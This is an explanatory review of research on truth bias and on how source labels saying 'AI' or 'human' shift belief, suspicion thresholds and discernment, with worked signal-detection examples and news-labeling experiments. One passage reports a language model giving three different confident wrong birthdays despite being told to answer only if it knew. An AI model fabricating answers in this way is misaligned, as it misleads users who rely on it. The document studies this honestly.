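# Truth bias toward statements attributed to AI systems and to humans

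## Truth bias, the truth default and source labels

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true or honest more often than not, regardless of whether they are. Deception researchers have found it repeatedly since the early 1980s, nearly always by having one person judge another person's words. People now also read many statements that come from AI systems or are labeled as coming from them, and they may or may not believe these as readily.

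Experimenters study truth bias toward AI and human statements by changing the source label, which tells readers that a statement came from an AI or a human, whether or not it did. The results are hard to interpret without some background on how people believe each other and what "trust" means, since the word covers several judgments.

### From belief to suspicion

The communication researcher Timothy Levine offers an influential explanation of truth bias in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014). Levine claims that people listening to others start out in a state of passive belief, which he calls the truth default. In this state, the thought that a message might be a lie doesn't occur to them, so they believe it without weighing whether it is honest.

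Listeners leave the truth default only in response to what Levine calls a trigger. They may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie or seems shifty. The message may contradict itself or something the listener knows, or a third party may warn of a lie. A weak trigger can have no effect, but a strong one, or several together, makes the listener suspicious. A suspicious listener suspends judgment and looks for evidence.

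Suppose a man selling a used car says it has had one owner, and the buyer accepts this without question. Then she notices how badly he wants to close the deal today, and it occurs to her that he might be lying, so she asks for the papers. If they list three owners, she concludes that he lied. If they list one, she actively judges him honest, which differs from her earlier unquestioning acceptance. If he can't find the papers, she may stay suspicious for a while, but Levine expects her to drift back eventually to the default of believing him.

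Levine assumes that it takes less to make someone suspicious than to make them conclude that a speaker lied. People should therefore often become suspicious and then let the suspicion go without reaching that conclusion. They can also reach it long after they first become suspicious, since when people do uncover a lie, it is usually later, through a confession or evidence.

*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory, in which people start from passive belief, with the adaptive lie detector account. In the adaptive account, people weigh whatever information they have by how telling they think it is, roughly as a Bayesian would, and they reach "lie" and "truth" by the same process. The two accounts lead to many of the same predictions about behavior, but they suggest different effects for source labels. If people always weigh evidence, the word "AI" should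 shift belief at least a little whenever readers find it informative. Under truth-default theory, the label should do little unless it works as a trigger.

### What asking can and cannot measure

The truth default, which is easily confused with truth bias, concerns whether a listener considers the possibility of deception at all. Truth bias is usually measured as the number of messages people judge truthful divided by the number they evaluate, with anything above 50% counting as truth bias (*Reasoning Isn't Enough*, 2025).

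To count how often people judge statements true, an experimenter has to ask them, and asking prompts them to consider whether the statements are true. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that in his own field a scale for rating honesty brings honesty to mind. A study that asks "is this true?" therefore ends the truth default before participants give their first answer. It can measure truth bias but not the truth default, because its participants are already thinking about truth.

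Levine's short essay *When to believe lies* illustrates the difference between truth bias and the truth default. He mentions his book on the theory, then remarks that until that sentence most readers won't have wondered whether he really wrote it. The remark ends the default by raising the question, but most readers will go on believing him, which is truth bias without the truth default.

The truth default itself has to be tested less directly. Levine (2014) describes experiments by David Clare in which participants heard true and false messages and wrote down what they were thinking, some of them before anyone had raised the subject of honesty. Fewer than 5% of those unprompted participants mentioned truth or deception, though the real figure could be higher because people may not write down every doubt. Levine (2021) adds evidence from psychology experiments in which research assistants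 pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting that particular lie is near zero.

Prompted accuracy is better than that, though not by the standard anyone would hope for. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. The people were right 50–53% of the time, about what a coin would manage, and judged 59–64% of messages honest. (How well AI systems detect lies is a different question from whether people believe them.)

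Those numbers are close to the results of a much larger meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarizes the meta-analysis, which covers more than 200 studies. Participants judged 54% of messages correctly, with 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies, and they called about 57% of messages true. These figures are consistent with each other if half the messages were lies. Participants called 53% of lies true, nearly as high a share as for truths.

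In an experiment that Levine ran with Steven McCornack in 1990, warning people about deception reduced their truth bias but did not remove it. Later work, which Levine (2021) reviews, found that suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. An AI label might also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, which is why researchers separate a judge's suspicion threshold (how much evidence of truth the judge requires before answering "true") from discernment (how well the judge tells true from false).

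### Why believing people usually works

Levine writes on his website that he first saw truth bias as the product of lazy thinking and nearly named his theory after it. He changed his mind because people don't lie very much, so the base rate of deception, the share of messages in a setting that are deceptive, is usually low.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% of the sample told almost half of all the lies. A single day is a small sample of a person's behavior, so Levine and two colleagues later had 632 people record their lies daily for 91 days. UAB News (2021) reports that about three-quarters told between zero and two lies a day, while roughly 6% averaged more than six. Lies made up about 7% of all communication, and most were white lies. Both studies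 rely on people admitting their lies, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

A simple formula, which Levine takes from work with Hee Sun Park, connects the base rate to accuracy:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If 7% of messages are lies, someone who believes everything is right 93% of the time. The average participant from the meta-analysis, who correctly judges 61% of truths and 47% of lies, would be right about 60% of the time in the same setting. This comparison is unfair to careful judges because laboratory tasks rarely let people check facts, and people who can check do much better. Still, checking takes effort, and nobody can do it for every sentence they hear. David Markowitz, quoted in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, adds that constant doubt would strain relationships.

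This defense of the default rests on facts about people, who mostly need a reason to lie and who grow up under rules against it, so it doesn't automatically apply to AI systems. People more often worry that a chatbot will be wrong than that it will lie, and how often it is wrong depends on the system and the question. Passive belief will serve a user well when the chatbot is nearly always right, but it will serve them badly when the chatbot tends to guess.

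### Honesty, accuracy, credibility and confidence

Truth-default theory is about honesty. Levine (2014) defines an honest message as one that lacks deceptive purpose, intent or awareness, so an honest message can be inaccurate. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* gives the example of a politician who believes a plainly false claim. The politician isn't lying, although a fact-checker would rightly mark the claim as false.

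Accuracy is a separate judgment about whether the claim is right. Credibility is a looser term for how believable a message or source seems. A reader can find something credible because the author seems sincere or well informed, or only because the prose is smooth. Attributed confidence is how sure an observer thinks a source is of its answer. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, measure it by showing participants another agent's choice and asking them to rate that agent's confidence from 0 to 100 on a slider. They point out that an adviser can seem confident in an answer the observer knows is wrong.

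In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They attribute such errors to training and testing that reward a guess over "I don't know", much as an exam does when a blank earns nothing.

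A user who sees only "15 June" may assume that the chatbot isn't trying to deceive her, since it has nothing to gain, and still think the date is probably wrong because she has heard that chatbots make up dates. She may also think the chatbot was confident, because it named an exact day without hedging. Her colleague assumes that computers get dates right and enters 15 June in the office calendar without considering whether the chatbot is honest. Asking them both whether they "trust" the chatbot would tell an experimenter very little, because the question doesn't separate judgments of honesty, accuracy and confidence.

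It is hard to say whether a chatbot was honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it to lie. A lie is a statement that contradicts that belief and is meant to convince someone, while a model is inaccurate if its belief is false. A model that gives three different dates for the same person's birthday has no belief by this standard, so none of the dates counts as a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which an honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe, so a model that guesses at birthdays is not honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers can't find out what a model takes to be true. Users still form impressions of a chatbot's honesty, and label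 experiments are about those impressions.

### The same words under different labels

The standard method is the identical-content design, in which only the source label changes. Suppose an experimenter writes 40 short statements about history, half of them true, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." Participants see all 40 and mark each one true or false. A random half of the participants see the label "written by an AI system", and the rest see "written by a history teacher". If the AI group marks fewer statements true, the label is responsible, because nothing else differed. Comparing real AI and human writing can't isolate the label's effect, because the texts would also differ in style, length and number of mistakes.

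The design works for behavior as well as text. Colombatto and Fleming showed participants "another person" and "a robot" doing a visual task, and used the same rules to generate the accuracy and response times of both.

Measuring how a source label affects trust requires an unlabeled comparison group. The experiment in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) presented comments, some with faulty reasoning, under a human label, an AI label, one of two mixed labels or no label. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, average trust was 3.69 for the human label and 2.88 for the AI label. Comments with no label scored 2.71, which was not statistically significantly different from the score for the AI label. The human label had raised trust, but without the unlabeled group, the gap could have been mistaken for a loss of trust caused by the AI label.

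### What people might presume about an AI

A reader who sees an AI label could presume one of three things about the text. The reader might presume that the AI is honest, as people do by default with each other. Levine (2026) applies his theory to AI along these lines in *Automated Trust*. He opens with students who used references that an AI had made up, and argues that people don't consider whether information is true unless something triggers them to.

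The reader might instead presume that the AI is accurate. One reason could be a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe its positive form as the idea that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a human. Or the reader might presume neither, perhaps because of algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs equally well or better.

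A reader who marks an AI-labeled statement "true" may be relying on the AI's honesty, its accuracy, or both. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she isn't owed a refund, she can see that the airline has a motive to mislead her, and by Levine's account that should make her suspicious even if she thinks the chatbot knows the rules. If the chatbot adds up her fare incorrectly, she has reason to doubt its accuracy but no particular reason to think it is lying. To find out which presumption people hold, an experimenter has to ask about honesty and accuracy separately, or use cases like these, where only one of them is in doubt.

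## How a suspicion threshold is measured

A source label could change a reader's suspicion threshold, discernment, or both. Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell these effects apart.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the idea with the example of a foggy night when you think someone is walking toward you. You combine the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and perhaps a trace of perfume into one impression. The impression is usually stronger when someone is there, but not always, so you make some mistakes wherever you draw the line between "yes" and "no".

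True statements tend to seem truer to a reader than false ones, but some sound odd, and some false statements sound right. The reader's suspicion threshold is how true a statement must seem before she answers "true". Her discernment is how much truer the true statements seem to her than the false ones, on average.

### Calculating d′ and c

Experimenters can't observe how true a statement seems to someone, so they work backwards from her answers. Treat a true statement as the signal. A hit is then a true statement that she judges true, and a false alarm is a false statement that she judges true. H is the share of true statements she accepts, and FA is the share of false statements she accepts. Discernment (d′) and the suspicion threshold (c) are:

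d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion matters because the same change in percentage points corresponds to a larger shift near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Raising H from 50% to 55% takes a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, while raising it from 94% to 99% takes 0.77.

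If a reader accepts false statements as often as true ones, d′ is 0. If d′ is 1, true and false statements are on average one standard deviation apart in how true they seem to her. When c is 0, her threshold is midway between the two averages, and she rejects true statements as often as she accepts false ones. A reader with a negative c is lenient, and one with a positive c is suspicious.

The meaning of a positive or negative c depends on what the researcher counts as the signal. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) treat checking AI-assisted work as a search for errors, so an error is the signal. A positive c then describes a lenient reader, who seldom flags anything.

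Bond and DePaulo's averages for lie detection correspond to an H of 0.61 and an FA of 0.53. These give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about −0.18, so the typical participant had very little discernment and was lenient.

The formulas fail if someone accepts every true statement or no false ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Landy describes a correction that adds half an answer to each count, as do Peh and colleagues. With this correction, a reader who accepts all 20 true statements gets an H of 20.5/21, or 0.976, instead of 1. Small tests are also noisy. With 20 true statements and an H of about 0.70, chance typically moves one person's H by ten percentage points, so researchers need many participants to detect a modest effect of a label.

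### Moving the threshold without changing discernment

In a hypothetical study, two groups of evaluators mark the same answers true or false. One group sees the answers labeled as human, and the other sees them labeled as AI.

- Human label: H = 0.70 and FA = 0.45, so d′ ≈ 0.65 and c ≈ −0.20.
- AI label: H = 0.65 and FA = 0.40, so d′ ≈ 0.64 and c ≈ −0.07.

The AI label has made the evaluators more suspicious, though still slightly lenient, and has left their discernment almost unchanged. They accept fewer false answers only because they accept fewer answers of every kind. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for claims illustrated with labeled AI images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*.

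Suppose instead that the AI label had raised H to 0.75 while lowering FA to 0.40. Then d′ would be about 0.93 and c about −0.21. The threshold would be the same as under the human label, but the evaluators would be much better at telling true from false. In both versions, the evaluators accept 40% of false answers instead of 45%. An experimenter who tested only false answers couldn't distinguish the two cases, and might conclude that the label had helped people spot errors when it had only made them reject answers more often.

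In experiments, a threshold can shift without a detectable change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on what came with them, so participants needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a comparison of accuracy alone would have suggested that the recommendations had no effect. There was also no significant difference in d′, but each person judged only 20 sets, so the study could have missed a small change. The study tested the effect of AI advice, not of a source label.

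A change in c doesn't show what caused it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied the same theory to language models, asking them whether using a tool in some situation was wise. Most models said "Yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant going ahead. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had a strong preference for the word "No" but a fairly neutral threshold apart from that preference. People may have similar habits. A reader unsure about an AI-labeled answer might press "false" because it feels safer, and an experimenter could check for this by asking some participants "Is this false?" instead.

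Dong and colleagues also warn against comparing c across tests, since its zero point depends on each test's mix of examples. A c of −0.20 for news headlines in one study and +0.10 for medical advice in another doesn't show that people are more suspicious about medicine. The identical-content design avoids this problem because both groups judge the same statements and only the difference in c between the groups matters.

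### The same shift at two base rates

Whether the AI label helps in the invented example depends on how many answers are false. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 answers, and her H and FA match her group's.

| | 10% false, human label | 10% false, AI label | 70% false, human label | 70% false, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 630 | 585 | 210 | 195 |
| True answers rejected | 270 | 315 | 90 | 105 |
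| False answers accepted | 45 | 40 | 315 | 280 |
| False answers rejected | 55 | 60 | 385 | 420 |
| False share of accepted answers | 6.7% | 6.4% | 60.0% | 58.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 68.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 61.5% |

When 10% of the answers are false, the evaluator with the AI label rejects 45 more true answers but only 5 more false ones, so her accuracy falls by four points. The share of false answers among those she accepts falls only from 6.7% to 6.4%. When 70% are false, the same change in threshold makes her reject 15 more true answers and 35 more false ones, so her accuracy rises by two points.

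Levine and Park's formula for accuracy, known as the Park–Levine model, accounts for the reversal, because it is a weighted average and the base rate sets the weights. In terms of H and FA:

accuracy = H × share true + (1 − FA) × share false

With the human label, accuracy rises in a straight line from 55% when every answer is false to 70% when every answer is true. With the AI label, it rises only from 60% to 65%. A more suspicious evaluator has a flatter line because she judges fewer answers to be true, which lowers her accuracy on true answers and raises it on false ones.

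The two lines cross where half the answers are false, and at that point both evaluators are right 62.5% of the time. This is a problem for researchers because deception experiments nearly always use an even split, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls ubiquitous. In such an experiment, the AI label in this example would not affect accuracy, although it would in almost any real setting.

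The base rate also distorts the usual measure of truth bias, the share of messages that people judge true. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that this share has always been above 50% in his research. In the example, the evaluator with the AI label accepts 62.5% of answers when 10% are false, but only 47.5% when 70% are false. By this measure she would seem to have lost her truth bias, even though her threshold hasn't moved and c is still slightly lenient.

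Experiments have supported the Park-Levine probability model fairly well. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 568 people in total. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61, and it made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Supporters of interpersonal deception theory, which treats deception as an exchange where both sides keep adjusting to each other, disputed the comparison with their theory in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015).

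The straight line holds only if H and FA stay the same as the base rate changes. An evaluator who keeps finding false answers may well become more suspicious, and then both would fall. The table is therefore best read as a comparison of two fixed thresholds, not as a forecast of how evaluators would behave after a few hundred false answers.

### Where the threshold should be

If suspicion helps in one setting and hurts in another, there should be a best threshold for each. Landy derives it from the base rate and from the value of each possible outcome. Measured from the midpoint, as c is here, it comes to:

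best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share false × cost of accepting a falsehood) / (share true × cost of rejecting a truth)]

"Cost" means how much worse the wrong answer is than the right one. The natural logarithm, ln, is negative for numbers below 1 and positive above 1. If half the statements are false and both errors are equally bad, the best c is 0. It rises as falsehoods become more common or more harmful, and falls as rejecting a true statement becomes more harmful.

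The invented evaluator has a d′ of 0.65. If 10% of answers are false and both errors are equally bad, her best c is about −3.4, which means accepting practically everything. She would be right 90% of the time, far more often than under either label in the table. If 70% are false, her best c is about +1.3, and she would be right about 71% of the time.

The harm from each kind of mistake can matter more than how often answers are false. If the answers are drug doses and accepting a false one does twenty times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the best c at a 10% error rate is about +1.2. In the table, the extra suspicion from the AI label at that error rate leads people to reject nine more true answers for every additional false one they reject. It reduces total harm only if accepting a false answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one. At a 70% error rate, it reduces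 total harm even if accepting a false answer is only half as harmful as rejecting a true one.

Because calculating the best c involves dividing by d′, the base rate matters more for people with poor discernment. The average participant in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis has a d′ of about 0.20. If 7% of messages are lies and both errors are equally bad, the best c for that person is almost −13, so they should accept practically every message. This is consistent with Levine's case for the truth default.

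A reader can rationally be more suspicious of an AI source than a human one if they have good reason to think that the AI is wrong more often or that its errors would do more harm. The mere fact that the source is an AI is not enough. If the AI is more accurate, the reader should be less suspicious of it, other things being equal.

What about errors that are harder to spot, perhaps because the AI writes so fluently? One might expect these to call for more suspicion, but they don't always. Harder errors lower d′, which pushes the best threshold further in whichever direction the base rate and costs already favor. If few answers are false and mistakes are cheap, a reader who can't tell which answers are wrong should accept even more of them. If falsehoods are common or dangerous, she should reject more. (If she can look the answer up, she should often do that instead, and the formula leaves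 that option out.)

A small difference in expected error rates is enough to justify a shift of the size in the example. The AI label raised c by about 0.13. With a d′ of 0.65 and both kinds of mistake equally bad, that is the right adjustment for a reader who expects the AI to be wrong about 10.8% of the time and the human 10%. If she expects the AI to be wrong 20% of the time and the human still 10%, she should raise her threshold by about 1.2.

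However, inferring people's beliefs from their thresholds this way would be a mistake. Landy reports that when experimenters change base rates or payoffs, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. A small shift under an AI label might come from readers who think AI is slightly less reliable, or from readers who think it is much less reliable and underreact. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. An experimenter needs to know the base rate and the stakes to tell which of these a reader has.

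*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets in which people made a judgment with advice from an AI, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Treating the first figure as the hit rate and the second as the false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means people were quite suspicious of the AI's advice when it disagreed with them.

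Yet the AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c would have been about −1.1. People's final answers were right in only about 52% of the disagreements, so they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. These are averages over very different tasks, and in some of them the best threshold was surely higher. We also can't tell from these figures whether people distrusted the advice because it came from an AI. They may have been attached to their own first answers, and would perhaps have been just as stubborn with a human adviser.

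### What mean ratings can and cannot show

Many experiments ask participants to rate how true or credible a statement is, often from 1 to 4 or from 1 to 6, instead of asking for a plain "true" or "false". They then report the mean rating under each label. If participants saw the same statements with randomly assigned labels, a difference in means is good evidence that the label changed the ratings, but much weaker evidence about c or d′.

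Suppose the mean rating on a 1–4 scale is 2.7 under a human label and 2.5 under an AI label, and half the statements are false. Ratings might be 0.2 lower under the AI label for true and false statements alike, which looks like greater suspicion. Or they might be the same for true statements and 0.4 lower for false ones, which looks like better discernment. The overall mean is the same either way. Studies that ask about trust in an article or a comment often don't establish which statements are true, so researchers can't calculate d′ from them.

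The gap between the mean ratings of true and false statements is a poor measure of discernment because it also depends on the raters' thresholds. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) explain why in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. Higham used to mark essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%. When he moved to Britain, he had to bring his average down to about 62%. He thought no less of the essays, but he required a better essay for any given mark. People who rate statements also have to decide how true a statement must seem to earn each rating, so a 1–6 scale involves five thresholds and a 1–4 scale involves three.

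Higham and colleagues calculated the mean ratings that three imaginary groups would give true and fake news on a 1–7 scale if each group had a d′ of exactly 1. The first group uses the whole scale and gives true news a mean of 4.50 and fake news 3.50, a gap of about 1.00. The second demands more evidence for every rating, and its gap is 1.18. The third gives mostly 1s and 7s, and its gap is 2.18. The third group seems more than twice as discerning as the first, although they differ only in how often they use extreme ratings.

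A source label could easily affect how readers use the rating scale. If an AI label makes them less sure of themselves, they may avoid the ends of the scale, which will shrink the gap between their ratings of true and false statements. A researcher could then report that the label reduced discernment when it only made people rate more cautiously.

Researchers studying misinformation have mistaken a shift in the suspicion threshold for better discernment. In one experiment, participants rated the reliability of social media posts before and after playing *Bad News*, a game meant to teach people to recognize fake news. Ratings fell for both true and fake posts, but further for fake ones, and the experimenters concluded that the game had improved discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a measure that depends much less on how people use the scale. Discernment hardly changed,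 going from 0.82 to 0.83, while the threshold shifted clearly toward suspicion.

The discernment measure uses the full set of ratings. On a 1–6 scale, the researcher first counts only a rating of 6 as "true" and calculates H and FA, then repeats the calculation counting 5 and 6 as "true", then 4 to 6, and so on. This gives five pairs of H and FA, or three on a 1–4 scale. Plotting H against FA produces a curve, and the area under it measures discernment. An area of 0.5 corresponds to chance and 1 to perfect discernment. For the three imaginary groups, the area varied by only 0.019.

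Researchers can use the same pairs to see how the thresholds changed. If readers who see an AI label give fewer ratings of 4 or above to true and false statements alike, c at that cut will be higher, and the researchers can check whether the other cuts moved too. A rating study can measure both suspicion and discernment if it includes true and false statements and the researchers keep the individual ratings. Readers can't recover either measure from a paper that reports only the mean ratings.

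## How far an AI label lowers belief in the same statement

People usually believe the same statement slightly less when it has an AI label. In most experiments the drop is less than 5% of the rating scale, and in some it is too small to detect. Nearly all of this research is about news, and most of it reports mean ratings, so it gives more evidence about how far belief falls than about how well people tell true statements from false ones.

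### Headlines from an "AI reporter"

A few months before ChatGPT came out, Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test, described in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*. They asked whether readers would find AI news more accurate, because AI seems impartial, or less accurate, because people dislike seeing it replace humans.

In the first experiment, 3,029 Americans each rated the accuracy of 30 to 42 real headlines about COVID-19, shown with photographs, on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Half of the headlines were true and half were false, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. Before the ratings, the researchers told a random subset of participants that AI reporters had written the headlines, and told the rest that human reporters had. They also told everyone that the reporters had worked from the information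 available at the time, so that nobody would assume the AI had better access to data.

The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.076 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This is the drop you would get if one rating in 13 fell by a single point. The paper writes it as "7.6pp", but this does not mean that 7.6% of readers stopped believing the headlines. As a rough guide, a shift of this size would lead a reader who would otherwise have marked half of the headlines true to mark about 47% of them true.

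The effect was small but very consistent. Ratings were lower under the AI label for 41 of the 42 headlines, by up to 0.20 points. The label lowered ratings by 0.068 points for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated true headlines only about 0.31 points higher than false ones, so the label's effect was about a quarter the size of that gap.

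In the second experiment, 1,005 people each saw 20 headlines, some labeled as written by an AI and some by a human. The AI label lowered belief by 0.145 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, almost twice the drop in the first experiment, and this time it lowered belief in every headline.

Seeing both labels may enlarge the effect because it lets people compare them. If every headline is attributed to an AI reporter, participants can tell the headlines apart only by their content. When the label varies, they are more likely to notice it and consider whether it matters. They may also guess what the experiment is about and give the answers they think the researchers expect, which would enlarge the measured effect even if the label didn't change their beliefs.

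At the end of each experiment, Longoni and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the reporters to write accurate headlines and how capable they thought the reporters were. AI reporters scored 0.73 points below human ones in the first experiment and 0.64 below in the second. People apparently held much the same opinion of AI reporters in both experiments, but let it affect their ratings of particular headlines more in the second, where they could see the two kinds of reporter side by side. A social media feed with labels on some posts resembles the second experiment more than the first.

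### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Longoni and colleagues told their participants that AI reporters worked "with limited to no human intervention". Real labels seldom include such a description, so readers have to guess how much the AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024) investigated these guesses in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, using two studies with 4,976 people in total.

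In the first study, Americans saw 16 news stories laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the headlines, using the original articles, and humans had written the rest. Altay and Gilardi randomly divided participants into five groups:

- One group saw no labels.
- One saw an AI label on every AI-written headline.
- One saw an AI label on only half of the AI-written headlines.
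- One saw an AI label on half of the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half of the human-written ones.
- One saw a "False" label on every false headline and no AI labels.

Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, from 1 ("Certainly False") to 6 ("Certainly True"), and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them. Across both kinds of rating, the AI label lowered scores by 2.66 percentage points and the "False" label lowered them by 9.33, or about 0.16 and 0.56 points on the six-point scale. Readers were somewhat wary of headlines labeled "AI-generated", but they didn't take the label to mean "false". The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of unlabeled headlines or on trust in the news.

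Labeling every AI-written headline lowered the headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written versions of the same stories, so labeling roughly canceled that advantage.

The second study, with about 3,000 people in the US and the UK, tested why. All participants read that any AI-generated headlines would carry a label. One group then saw no labels, which implied that humans had written everything. The other groups saw labels on the AI-written headlines. Some of these people read no definition of "AI-generated", and the rest read one of three:

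- A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources.
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points among people given no definition of it and by 0.08 points among people told it meant that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi found no significant drop with either of the milder definitions. The similar drops in the first two groups suggest that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

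Participants' own answers mostly agree with this. Altay and Gilardi asked people who had been given no definition what "AI-generated" means. They agreed most strongly that AI wrote the whole article, which scored 5.11 on a seven-point agreement scale. That AI chose the topic scored 3.29, below the midpoint. If full automation bothers readers, the cause is probably the writing and not the choice of topic, but the experiment varied the two together and can't confirm this.

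The result may instead mean that readers want a person to be responsible for the article, however much of it the AI wrote. Only the two milder definitions mention a journalist. An experiment could test this explanation by describing an article as written entirely by AI and then checked by an editor. The differences between definitions were also small, and among Americans alone, only the mildest definition differed significantly from no definition.

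In *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, Liçenji and Hoxha (2026) concluded that readers are more likely to be skeptical when a disclosure implies full automation and does not mention human oversight. They also distinguish a label that names an AI as the author from a notice that discloses some use of AI. Both prompt readers to consider whether an AI is competent to write the story, but the notice also draws attention to how the newsroom works and who is accountable.

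In interviews for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures to a single line, but most of the others wanted one line with the option of seeing more. The paper concludes that only some disclosures lower trust.

Small wording changes seem to matter less than these assumptions. Altay and Gilardi changed their label from "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" to "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" between studies and still found a penalty. They also note that their effects were about as large as those found by Longoni and colleagues, who compared AI labels with human labels rather than with no label. This suggests that people assume unlabeled headlines are written by humans. They may not always assume this about unlabeled text, since in *Label Over Logic?* people trusted unlabeled comments about as little as AI-labeled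 ones.

### The penalty in a national sample

Participants in most of these experiments had signed up to take online surveys and may be unusually comfortable with technology. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample of 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses.

In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a disclaimer that read "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered readers' confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. Giving only the arguments in favor of basic income, instead of both sides, lowered it by 0.101 points.

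Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. They expected this to draw attention to the label and make it lower ratings more. Instead, the label lowered ratings by 0.243 points without the introduction and by only 0.083 with it.

They suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal, so the label came as less of a shock. The introduction also said that news organizations had started using AI "to help produce" reports, which implies that people were still involved. Altay and Gilardi found that readers otherwise assume full automation, so this wording may have helped by correcting that assumption. The introduction may also have made people suspect that AI was involved in the *unlabeled* article, so the label had less effect. Confidence in the unlabeled article was 0.053 points lower after the introduction, which gives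 this explanation some support, though the difference could be due to chance. Confidence in the labeled article was 0.107 points higher, so most of the change happened among people who saw the label.

If unfamiliarity causes part of the penalty, it should shrink as people get used to AI. Only 7% of the British public used ChatGPT weekly at the time, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, and many more people use such systems now. However, familiarity could also make readers warier if they keep finding mistakes in AI articles. Repeating this experiment today would be a good way to test whether the penalty has shrunk or grown.

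The label also made people slightly less interested in learning about basic income. It did not detectably change their support for it, which suggests that a message can lose some credibility without becoming less persuasive.

### Small penalties and null results

Meta-analyses have also pooled experiments on news. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants and found no overall difference in credibility between automated and human-written news. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) covered 30 experiments and found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 41 effects from 31 studies and found that AI labels slightly lowered the credibility of both the source and the message.

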